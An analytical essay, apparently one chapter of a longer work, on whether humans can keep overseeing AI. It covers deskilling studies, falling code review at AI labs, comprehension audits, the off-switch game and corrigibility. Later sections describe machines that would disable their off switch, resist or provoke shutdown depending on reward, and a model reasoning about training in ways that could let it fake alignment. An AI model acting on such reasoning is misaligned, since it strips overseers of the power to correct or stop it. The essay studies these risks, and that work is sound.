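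She can at least recognise a good answer to those questions, because she knows what the meetings are for and can ask the students. A medical system that chose treatments with benefits forty years away could also stay within every written limit, but no count of meetings or similar measure would show whether it was serving its purpose. Only limits that people can verify without judging the result would still work, such as a maximum dose or a ban on changing a prescription. Each such limit would also rule out some of the treatments that might have made the system worth using.

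## How relying on automation changes the overseer

A limit such as a maximum dose protects people only while someone is able and willing to check that the system stays within it. Shneiderman's chart classifies systems by their design, so a pump or an agent stays in the same quadrant until someone redesigns it, even if its overseers change a great deal. Their attention can lapse and recover within minutes, their skills fade and return more slowly, and work that nobody has read piles up. If automation causes these changes, it reduces human control over time.

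### Better routine results, worse recoveries

Human factors researchers have tested this by giving people the same task with different amounts of automation and, in some experiments, making the automation fail. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" means degree of automation). They found that more automation improved performance when the automation worked but worsened performance when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

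The experiments measured performance in different ways, so the researchers compared ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the versions of the task by how automated they were and by how well people did, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if performance always rose with automation and −1 if it always fell. The correlation averaged 0.51 across 16 experiments in normal operation, and −0.34 across nine experiments when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand. Because these correlations use only ranks, they show how consistently performance rose or fell with automation, but not by how much.

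The trade-off seemed steepest where the machine went from analysing a situation to choosing what to do about it. A doctor given an automated diagnosis still has to think about the patient to pick a treatment, but may not if the machine also recommends one. In six experiments that included this shift, the correlations were 0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. Only two of the six tested people after a breakdown, so the second figure is weaker evidence than it looks.

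These experiments are fairly direct evidence against non-interference, because they compare versions of one task that differ in how much the machine does. But most participants were students who had learned the task for the experiment, so they had no long-practised skill to lose. They had probably just lost track of what was happening.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the results apply to experts in complex jobs. Only four of the 18 experiments used people who weren't students, and their results showed no common pattern. Air traffic controllers did about equally well whatever the degree of automation, while military personnel routing unmanned aircraft did worse in normal operation with more automation. In a later experiment, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019),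 licensed crews followed realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. More automation made them more aware of the situation, and they handled failures no worse.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested a failure of the equipment rather than of the automation. The automation guided crews through procedures for a pressure relief system, and it kept working when a valve in that system would not close, so they do not find it surprising that it helped. They add that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to show a difference, and that the crews' own ratings suggested they felt less involved with more automation. Even so, they accept that nobody yet knows how far the lumberjack effect extends to complex real workplaces.

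Both sides could be right about what they measured. Automation that works may help experts understand a failing plant. But when the automation itself fails, which is the situation an overseer has to deal with, the same experts may be worse off than if they had never had it.

### Attention

Bainbridge had noted that people quickly stop attending to a display on which little happens. Research on cars suggests that what they do with the spare time matters too. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers who took up other tasks were less aware of their situation than people driving manually, whether they were using highly automated driving or adaptive cruise control, which only manages speed and distance. Drivers using cruise control still have to watch the road, while those in highly automated cars can look away.

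Automation gives people a chance to stop paying attention, but they may not take it. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often, and others did not.

Overseers in offices may lose interest because of how organisations define their job. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked four groups of three people to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes to check the marks on 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes, settle borderline cases, or pick answers that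 were easy and enjoyable to grade. Picking easy answers is a poor way to find errors, since an AI system may well be most reliable on those. Two short sessions with 12 people can't show how attention changes over months, but they suggest why a conscientious person might give up.

Better displays are one possible remedy. A presentation hosted by NASA recommends making automation transparent so that people stay aware of what it is doing. The 2014 meta-analysis found no benefit from better displays, but it had too few experiments to rule one out. A comprehension gap also limits how much displays can help, because an overseer can see everything a system does and still be unable to tell whether any of it is wrong.

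### Skills that people stop using

The best-known recent evidence on lost skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

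*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021, then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

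The study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because nobody assigned patients at random to the earlier or the later period. The later patients were younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but the two groups may also have differed in unmeasured ways. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect what they found. The number of advanced adenomas per examination also hardly changed. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the result as a signal from a single study that others still need to test.

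A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of examinations before they had AI, 31.5% while they used it and 30.0% after they gave it up. The difference between the first and last periods was not significant.

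The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors no longer use AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it and may have had little to lose by stopping.

The effect appeared within three months in doctors with an average of 28 years' experience, so it also looks more like a change of habit than a lost skill. Zhou mentions an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when they had AI. Doctors used to waiting for a marker to appear might search less thoroughly when they work without AI. That habit would presumably be easier to correct than a lasting loss of skill.

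Even a temporary decline in doctors' unaided performance would make results fall further when the system is switched off. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. Suppose a clinic starts at the Polish rate of 28.4% and rises to 36.5% with AI. If it switched the AI off on the first day, its rate would fall by 8.1 points. If its doctors' unaided rate later fell to 22.4%, switching the AI off would lower the clinic's rate by 14.1 points, about 74% more. Patients would still be better off overall than before the AI was introduced, unless it was off more than 57% of the time. The clinic's managers would still have the right to withdraw the tool, but they would have much more reason to keep it.

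Budzyń and colleagues recognise that if using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, some trials may have exaggerated how much AI helps by comparing it with doctors it had already affected.

### Skills that people never learn

Experts who learned their job before automation may keep an organisation going for decades, but their successors may have less skill to begin with. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments from 2026 in which Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with AI help and some without. Those with AI help ended up worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding faults in it, and on average they did not save a significant amount of time.

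This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Polish study, because participants were randomly assigned to use AI or not. They were learning something new, so the study doesn't show that experienced programmers forget what they know. But the skills that suffered are the ones people need to review code written by someone else or by an AI system. In ten years, a company could therefore find that few of the people authorized to approve its code are able to judge it.

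The less experienced doctors in Norway partly fit this pattern. Pedersen and colleagues had expected them to learn from the AI and keep the benefit. The doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before they had AI, 39.5% while they used it, and 36.3% afterwards. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the final rate was no real improvement on the first. However, three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest gain.

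### Laboratories that stop reading their own code

AI companies are now an important test of whether people can keep understanding work they have largely automated. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and that AI at least collaborated on more than 90%. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

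Bodkin and colleagues point out that "leads" here means the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. This definition doesn't require anybody to understand the work, since a person could do all of this by running the program, seeing that it fails and asking for another attempt. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing.

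Remarks like these are anecdotes, and the companies don't publish measurements of how well their staff understand the work. So Bodkin and colleagues examined public projects on GitHub, where programmers propose changes in "pull requests" and colleagues can comment on particular lines. The study covered 2,135 projects from 224 organisations involved in AI, with between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. It compared the first quarter of 2024, when the researchers' methods detected no AI-written code, with the nine months to June 2026.

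Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments people made on specific lines, divided by the number of lines changed, fell to 36% of its starting level in pull requests with detectable AI use and to 46% in the others. These figures cover only pull requests that a person had reviewed.

About 80% of the pull requests without detected AI use still received a formal review from someone other than the author, the same as before. For accounts with at least 300 accepted changes in a quarter, the share of changes reviewed this way fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% if one counts only projects that were active throughout.

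Reviewers seem to have been writing about as many comments as before but spreading them over more code, so the drop in comments per line doesn't appear to be due to laziness. The median regular contributor who showed signs of using AI was submitting about three times as much code as in early 2024. If each line received 36% as many comments, that contributor would have received about 1.1 times as many comments in total. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an average across all projects.

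Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention. Reviewers may comment less because the code has fewer faults, or because they now privately ask an AI system about it. The fall in comments on apparently human code might be unrelated to AI, or might reflect AI use that the researchers couldn't detect. Volunteers on a public project also have different incentives from employees of an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline suggestive, which seems right.

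### Too much to read, or too hard

Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of changes in these projects to overwhelm reviewers before the difficulty does. An engineer whose agents make a thousand changes a day might be able to understand any one of them in an afternoon, but she doesn't have time to do that for them all. Her company could hire more reviewers, slow its agents down or check a sample. Excessive volume therefore makes control expensive, but a comprehension gap may make it impossible however much the company spends.

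Leaving work unread can make later work harder to understand. Suppose an engineer can follow a change to a program only if she knows ten earlier changes. If she has read a random 90% of the program's history, she will know all ten about 35% of the time. If she has read a random half, she will know all ten about 0.1% of the time. Real engineers choose what to read more sensibly, and good documentation can replace some of the reading. But a team that falls far enough behind may become practically unable to understand code that any of them could once have understood.

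This can happen even when the agents aren't superhuman at programming, as long as they are fast and their work is good enough that reading each change seems like a waste of time.

### Practice without the machine

The traditional remedy for fading skills is to practise without the machine, in a simulator or by occasionally switching the automation off. The Polish doctors had in effect been doing this. Of the study's 1,382 examinations after the AI arrived, they did 648 (47%) without it. If AI did cause the fall in their detection rate, doing nearly half the examinations without it did not prevent the fall. They might have done better if someone had told them how well they were performing without AI.

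Training also has to anticipate what will go wrong. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) discusses the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots did not know its flight-control software existed. Boeing had insisted that pilots who had flown earlier 737s needed no new training. A few hours in a simulator might have prevented both crashes, but only if somebody had thought to simulate that failure. Hollnagel and Dekker argue more generally that work never goes quite as its designers imagine, and that people make up the difference by improvising. That difference is likely to be larger with a system that finds options nobody has considered.

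Practice can at best keep people as good as they were. This is valuable in colonoscopy, because doctors working unaided still find many adenomas. It is less useful to someone overseeing a system that has always been better than she is. She would do better to practise judging the system's work on cases with known answers.

### Testing whether people still understand

People who stop approving each step may still be in control if they watch the work and intervene when something looks wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on how often their staff intervene in what agents do. Bodkin and colleagues consider these figures the closest thing to a published measure of understanding, but they count an engineer who spots a flaw in the reasoning the same as one who only sees that the program has crashed. If the rate falls, the agents may have improved or the people may have stopped looking.

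According to Bodkin and colleagues, Lin and colleagues proposed in 2026 that oversight is no longer meaningful when people's understanding falls below a minimum level, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. They suggest checking periodically whether people can still explain the work without AI help. The idea is useful because it gives an organisation a reason to act before something goes wrong. But a single fixed threshold is unlikely to be enough, because people need better judgement to override machines usefully as the machines become more accurate.

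Bodkin and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure, which they call a comprehension audit:

1. Independent auditors, who know the company's systems well, choose a piece of work such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained.
2. They study it without telling the people responsible, then call a meeting at short notice.
3. For up to about ninety minutes, those people explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. They can use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions.
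4. The auditors decide whether the team understood the work when they approved it. No individual has to know everything, but somebody has to be able to explain each important part.
5. If the team fails, the company pauses the release of anything that depends on the work until the team has put this right. Repeated failures cost the team its authority to release anything.

The audits resemble a doctoral thesis defense. Auditors can follow up a rehearsed answer with a question the team didn't expect, which viewers of STOC's videos can't do. Nobody is to face personal consequences for a bad result, because people who fear for their jobs would have more reason to bluff.

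Because audits take a sample, a company needs relatively few of them to discover a widespread problem. If a team would fail on a share *p* of its work, the chance that *n* random audits reveal at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the team doesn't understand a quarter of its work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of revealing at least one failure. If it doesn't understand 5%, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. Sampling can therefore show that people have generally stopped reading, but it is unlikely to find a single misunderstood change that causes a disaster.

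Audits also don't require staff to explain the hardest part, why a model behaves as it does, beyond what the industry generally knows. Staff must thoroughly understand the design, the code and the process, and know the results well. The exemption is sensible, since every team would otherwise fail, but it means an audit could confirm that people understand how they built a system while nobody understands what the system has learned. Audits therefore help more with the volume of material staff must understand than with its difficulty.

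The audits are so far only a proposal. Bodkin and colleagues want a laboratory to try them first without binding consequences, and admit that developing the grading standards will take practical experience. Their best evidence that the audits would change behaviour is a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system more carefully.

### The pressure to leave people out

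A company that makes sure its staff understand everything will probably move more slowly than one that doesn't. Suppose two laboratories each spend a fifth of their research time reading and explaining what their agents have done. Both might prefer this to neither doing so. But if one stopped, it would have a quarter more time for new research, and the other would have to follow or fall behind. The benefit would be immediate, but the harm from not understanding the work might not appear for years.

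Bodkin and colleagues accept that laboratories might weaken the audits for this reason, but reply that there is also pressure against doing so, because company leaders have good reason to fear losing track of what they are building. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has asked governments to make such access compulsory. These are real concessions from competing companies, but neither promise includes testing what the staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that the strongest protection would be an external requirement that applied to every competitor.

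Some developers want to remove people from the process entirely. Bodkin and colleagues mention a research agenda for automating AI research without human inspection, and a startup called Recursive that relies on automated review to catch its systems cheating. Both groups acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to make this safe. Their approach would be reasonable if AI reviewers were demonstrably better than human ones, but an organisation whose staff no longer understood the work would struggle to show this.

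When programmers wrote all the code themselves, they could hardly avoid learning how a lot of it worked, so no competitor could save money by doing without that understanding. Once agents write the code, understanding it becomes a separate activity with its own budget, which somebody has to defend every year to people who can point out that the program runs well. A defender of non-interference could blame the pressure to save money rather than the automation, as with the staff who watch a hospital's pain pumps, but automation is what makes this saving possible.

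## Whether a better-informed machine would accept correction

People may still be able to switch off a system they no longer understand, so this seems the form of control most likely to last. Unlike a dishwasher, an AI agent that pursues a goal over many steps might be able to interfere with its off switch. It could have a reason to do so even without a survival instinct, because almost any goal is harder to achieve once the machine is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

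### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine would have reason to leave its switch alone. Their game has one person and one machine, which is considering an action and has three options:

- act at once without consulting the person, for instance by disabling the switch;
- switch itself off;
- propose the action and wait, so that she can either allow it or switch the machine off.

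The machine's goal is to do what is best for her, but it isn't certain what that is. She can't write down everything she wants, so her decision gives the machine information it lacks.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and stopping is worth 0. Acting at once is then worth −2 on average. If the machine waits and she always decides correctly, she allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than acting at once or stopping, however confident the machine is.

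Real people do make mistakes. If she errs at rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*.

The machine's best alternative to waiting is to switch itself off, which is worth 0, so waiting is better when *e* is below about 43%. If the machine is instead 99% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so waiting is better only when *e* is below about 2%.

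| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Best alternative to waiting | Waiting pays if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Switching itself off, worth 0 | 43% of the time |
| 80% | Acting, worth 4 | 33% |
| 90% | Acting, worth 7 | 18% |
| 99% | Acting, worth 9.7 | 2% |
| 99.9% | Acting, worth 9.97 | 0.2% |

Better knowledge therefore weakens the machine's reason to defer. The decline starts at 67% confidence, where acting and stopping are equally attractive and the machine would wait for anyone who was right more than half the time. A machine that became 99% sure the action was bad would also gain little from her opinion, but it would switch itself off. Higher stakes strengthen the reason to defer. If a bad action caused a loss of 2,000 instead of 20, a machine that was 99% sure of a good result would still wait for anyone who erred less than about 33% of the time.

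Much the same calculation showed when an overseer's interventions do more good than harm, which an organisation could use to decide whether to keep the overseer. In this case, the machine does the calculation itself and can act on the result.

The pattern doesn't depend on these particular numbers. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) also reduces the game to two probabilities, that the action is the better choice and that the person acts rationally. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people seldom make the worst mistakes. That assumption is realistic, but it makes little difference when the machine is confident. In the 99% case, even a person who never let a bad action through would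 have to stop fewer than about 2% of the good ones for the machine to accept correction.

Their example of a person the machine shouldn't defer to is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car has little uncertainty about what to do, and the toddler couldn't recognise a fault in its driving, so giving the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible. An overseer with a comprehension gap could be in much the same position, at least on the task in question.

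### Knowing what will happen and knowing what people want

A machine can predict results better than any person and still not know how much people want them. Suppose a medical system predicts that an operation will give a patient four more years of life but take away her voice. It may make such predictions far better than any surgeon, but she is still the authority on whether the extra years are worth losing her voice. If the system can describe the outcome in words she understands, it has a good reason to ask her, and she is unlikely to give the wrong answer.

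A machine has much less reason to ask a person before acting when she can't understand or judge the result. She is then wrong more often as the machine becomes more certain, and both changes make waiting for her answer less worthwhile. A machine that had seen enough of her choices might also become confident about what she wants.

People may know facts that the machine lacks, just as the radiologist knew which patients had recently had surgery. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an off switch can be useful for this reason even if the machine knows exactly what the person wants. But according to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the main result of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) is that private information can also lead even a machine with the right goals to resist shutdown.

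Suppose a factory machine proposes stopping a pump that looks healthy on the operator's screen. Nine times out of ten, stopping such a pump wastes money, so the operator refuses. This time the machine has detected a vibration that her screen doesn't show, and it has no way to send her the data. She has reasoned correctly and her goal is the same as the machine's, but the machine would get a better result by stopping the pump without asking. A screen that showed the vibration data would solve the problem only if she could interpret it.

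### What it costs to keep the machine waiting

Designers could make a machine less confident than its evidence justifies, so that it defers more often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this also makes the machine less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

Suppose the person in the example errs 10% of the time. When the machine is 60% sure, waiting for her decision is worth 4.6 more than its best alternative. When it is 99% sure, and its confidence is justified, waiting is worth 0.81 less than acting, a loss of about 8% of the action's value. Her power to stop the machine has changed from a benefit to a drawback, which is further evidence against non-interference.

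Making the machine wait may still be worthwhile, because the machine could be overconfident. Suppose only 80% of the actions it rates at 99% turn out to be good. Acting is then worth 4 and waiting 6.8, so waiting is better by 2.8. With these figures, making the machine wait is the better policy if there is more than about a 22% chance that it is this overconfident. If the person erred 30% of the time, that chance would have to be about 88%, so the case for waiting depends heavily on the person's accuracy.

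### Obedience and performance

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) looks beyond orders to stop. It studies a person who gives a machine a series of orders. She knows what she wants but sometimes orders the wrong thing. The paper compares a machine that does whatever she says with one that infers what she wants from all her orders so far, then does whatever serves that best.

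An ideal machine that infers what a person wants provably never does worse on average than one that simply obeys her, and it does better unless she always gives the right order. Its advantage comes only from disobeying, because both machines get the same result when they follow an order. In the long run, it follows her orders only when they are the best available. The more mistakes she makes, the more she eventually gains from its disobedience, although the machine takes longer to learn what she wants.

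Giving a machine goals and leaving it to pursue them resembles setting a thermostat instead of tending a fire, but someone can always turn a thermostat off. A machine that follows only the orders it judges best would treat a user's command to stop as evidence about her wishes, and would stop only if that evidence was convincing enough. She would still influence its goals, but she could no longer halt it when it disagreed with her.

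The proof also assumes that the machine has the right model of what can matter to her. Suppose a machine books her travel and accounts for price and speed, but not for the fact that buses make her ill. She asks for a train that is slower and more expensive than the bus. No weighting of price and speed could make the train the better choice, so the machine concludes that she has made a mistake and books the bus. It could keep doing this for years and become more confident each time.

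In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that machines missing a relevant consideration obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than machines that simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant considerations did much less harm, because the machine was more obedient than necessary but still eventually learned what the person wanted. They therefore recommend giving machines too many considerations rather than too few.

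They also propose a test in which the machine obeys a first batch of orders, ten in their simulation, and checks how often its interpretation of each order, taken alone, would have led it to the same action. If it often can't make sense of her orders, it has probably missed something she cares about and should keep obeying. For now, they advise erring towards obedience. Ryan Carey has made a related criticism of the approach behind the off-switch game. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) explains it, a machine with the wrong assumptions about people's values or rationality can resist correction even within a framework designed to prevent this.

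### Building deference in

In all these models, the machine defers because it expects to do better by deferring. Designers might instead try to make it accept correction whatever it expects. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a machine corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it, although most goals would give it a reason to resist. Such a machine would:

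- tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to change it or switch it off;
- not deceive or manipulate its programmers;
- repair broken safety measures, or at least report them;
- make sure that any new systems it builds are corrigible too.

They doubted that uncertainty about goals would be enough to make a machine accept correction. Suppose programmers tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by saying that they are dissatisfied. The machine is uncertain what satisfies people most, so it would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better. But it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it is uncertain only about how to satisfy them, and the programmers' mistake was to make satisfaction the goal.

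Soares and colleagues also reject penalties for bad behaviour. A machine that loses points for deception still has a reason to mislead its programmers in ways the definition of deception doesn't cover. They would rather build a machine that never searches for such loopholes than one whose search they expect to fail.

Rewarding the machine for shutting down when people press a button seems more promising, but the reward has to be about the right size. Suppose the machine gets 100 points for finishing its task, and there is a 30% chance that people will press the button first. It can give up 5 points to ensure that they press it or that they don't. The table shows its average score.

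| Points for shutting down | Leaves the button alone | Prevents the press | Provokes the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 95 | −5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| 150 | 115 | 95 | 145 |

If the reward for a button press is too low, the machine does best by protecting itself from the button. If it is too high, the machine does best by getting someone to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. The machine leaves the button alone only if the reward is between about 83 and 107 points.

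Designers therefore have to know roughly how much the machine could achieve if they left it running. This is especially hard when a system finds options nobody has considered. If it discovered a way to earn 200 points from its task, 100 points for allowing the button press would no longer be enough, and it would again score highest by preventing the press. Soares and colleagues discuss a technique from Stuart Armstrong that is meant to keep the two outcomes equal in value to the machine. But a machine that scores the same whether or not people press its button also gains nothing by repairing the button if it breaks.

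In 2015, researchers studying corrigibility knew of no design that met all their requirements, but the field has since made some progress on simplified cases. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes a small set of goals that guarantees corrigibility in a one-round off-switch game where the person and the machine each see only part of the situation. Paul Christiano takes a less formal approach. According to *The Veto Variable*, he thinks training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could plausibly make corrigibility stable. Developers wouldn't have to calculate exactly how much to reward the machine for accepting shutdown, but they would still have to find out whether the training had worked.

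If a constraint reliably made the machine accept correction, whether it stopped would no longer depend on how well informed it was. A machine with 99.9% confidence in its decision would defer to a person who erred 10% of the time, just as one with 60% confidence would. People would keep the power to stop the machine, but keeping that power would mean giving up more as the machine improved.

### A model that considers its own training

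Developers correct today's language models mostly by training them further, so a model that could predict how training would change it might behave so as to preserve its current goals. Soares and colleagues warned that a machine might go along with its programmers' wishes only until it was powerful enough to avoid correction.

There is now evidence that a model can do some of the reasoning this would require. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect future models. For example, it considered that a bad action might be rewarded and so become more likely later, and took this into account when it believed it was in training. They noticed this while reviewing transcripts from standard tests at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems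 for safety. The tests did not prompt this reasoning or mention training or future models.

GLM-5.3 appeared to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. The report is therefore not evidence that the model resists correction, and it does not cover off switches. Højmark and Newman worry that the same reasoning could let a model with bad goals behave well in training and pursue those goals afterwards. They guess that the model's habit grew out of earlier reasoning about how to earn rewards, and they want outsiders to study models throughout training as well as at the end.

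The off-switch game assumes that the person sees an honest proposal and then decides whether to switch the machine off. If a model chooses its behaviour with her reaction in mind, she no longer has independent evidence about whether it needs correcting. The model has then influenced when she will use the off switch, even if the switch works perfectly.

### Better at one task or better at everything

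The calculation in the off-switch game applies to one task at a time. It shows when a machine that knows more about a particular action would have a reason to bypass people, but not whether it could. A chess program can beat everyone who might switch it off, but none of its legal moves affects the switch. Milli and colleagues' results also concern performance on the task at hand. Soares and colleagues say corrigibility becomes a problem only when a machine is autonomous and generally intelligent enough to consider disabling its shutdown code, blocking the shutdown button, manipulating its programmers or building successors without buttons.

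The most pessimistic arguments are about machines that are better than people at nearly everything. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes limiting what such a machine can do from shaping its goals. Limits include sealed environments, off switches and tripwires that shut the machine down if it does something forbidden. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, cites Bostrom for the view that these are temporary measures at best. On this reasoning, a machine superior in every ability would also be better at finding gaps in its limits, including gaps in the judgement of the people who enforce them, so long-term safety would depend on the machine's goals.

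Yampolskiy argues that people can't fully control advanced AI. He points out that nobody has shown the problem to be solvable, even in principle. He studies the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to that would also cover easier cases. He also holds that partial safety is not good enough when humanity's survival is at stake.

Yampolskiy's method supports less than his conclusion suggests. Solving the worst case would solve the easier ones too, but failing to solve it doesn't show that the easier ones are unsolvable. He accepts this for simple systems and calls a program that plays tic-tac-toe fully controllable. Nearly all the systems that people will have to oversee in the next few years, including some that outperform their overseers at many tasks, fall between that program and his worst case. He leaves the average cases to future work. He would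 reply that advancing technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case, but that is a prediction about what they will choose to build.

### Limits outside the machine

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society while remaining tools. They reject the view of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is how much it can change in the world. They argue that people gained power over their environment mainly through tools, and can decide how much power to give AI. Their preferred controls include audits, fail-safes, circuit breakers that halt a process under set conditions, and "least privilege", which gives a system only the access its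 job requires.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan also doubts that machines will be vastly better than people at most jobs. Chess rewards computation, but he thinks that "most tasks aren't like chess". There may be a limit to how good a piece of writing can be, and medical research has to wait for knowledge that nobody has yet. AI's recent proofs fit this account, because mathematics needs no laboratory. But the account is about how far ahead machines will get in general, and a comprehension gap can open on a single task if the people overseeing that task fall behind.

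The case for limits in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* is more relevant to the off switch. The paper says that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to the systems, so that a system can't remove them by improving its own design. Suppose a company's agent can prepare payments, but a separate program releases them and won't send more than $10,000 a day. The agent may be 99.9% sure that a payment of $50,000 would be good for the company, but it can't send the money, whether or not it would choose to defer. Like any limit that people set in advance, this one blocks some good actions to prevent bad ones.

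In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position for a time of much faster progress in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they reject "technological determinism", the view that superintelligence will transform society by overcoming everything that slows it down. They see alignment, or giving AI the right goals, as only one of many defences, and they think the most neglected is society's resilience when something goes wrong.

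The two sides are partly answering different questions. Bostrom and Yampolskiy ask whether people could contain a machine superior in every respect, including at escaping, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether people have to let capable machines become that powerful. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people don't have to, people might still be able to stop a system that outperforms them at many tasks. But that ability would depend on people continuing to withhold access from the system.

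Companies will have reasons to loosen the limits on their agents. If the payments agent were right about 999 large payments out of 1,000, the company would lose money every day it kept the limit, and its managers would probably raise it. They would have to judge whether that was safe, often from records the agent had helped to produce. Carlsmith points out in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* that power people hand over voluntarily makes it easier for AI to misuse the rest. For example, AI systems could more easily sabotage a laboratory's cybersecurity if they were already doing most of its security work. A company that relies on external limits therefore has to keep its agents away from the systems that enforce them, even when the agents would maintain those systems better than its staff.
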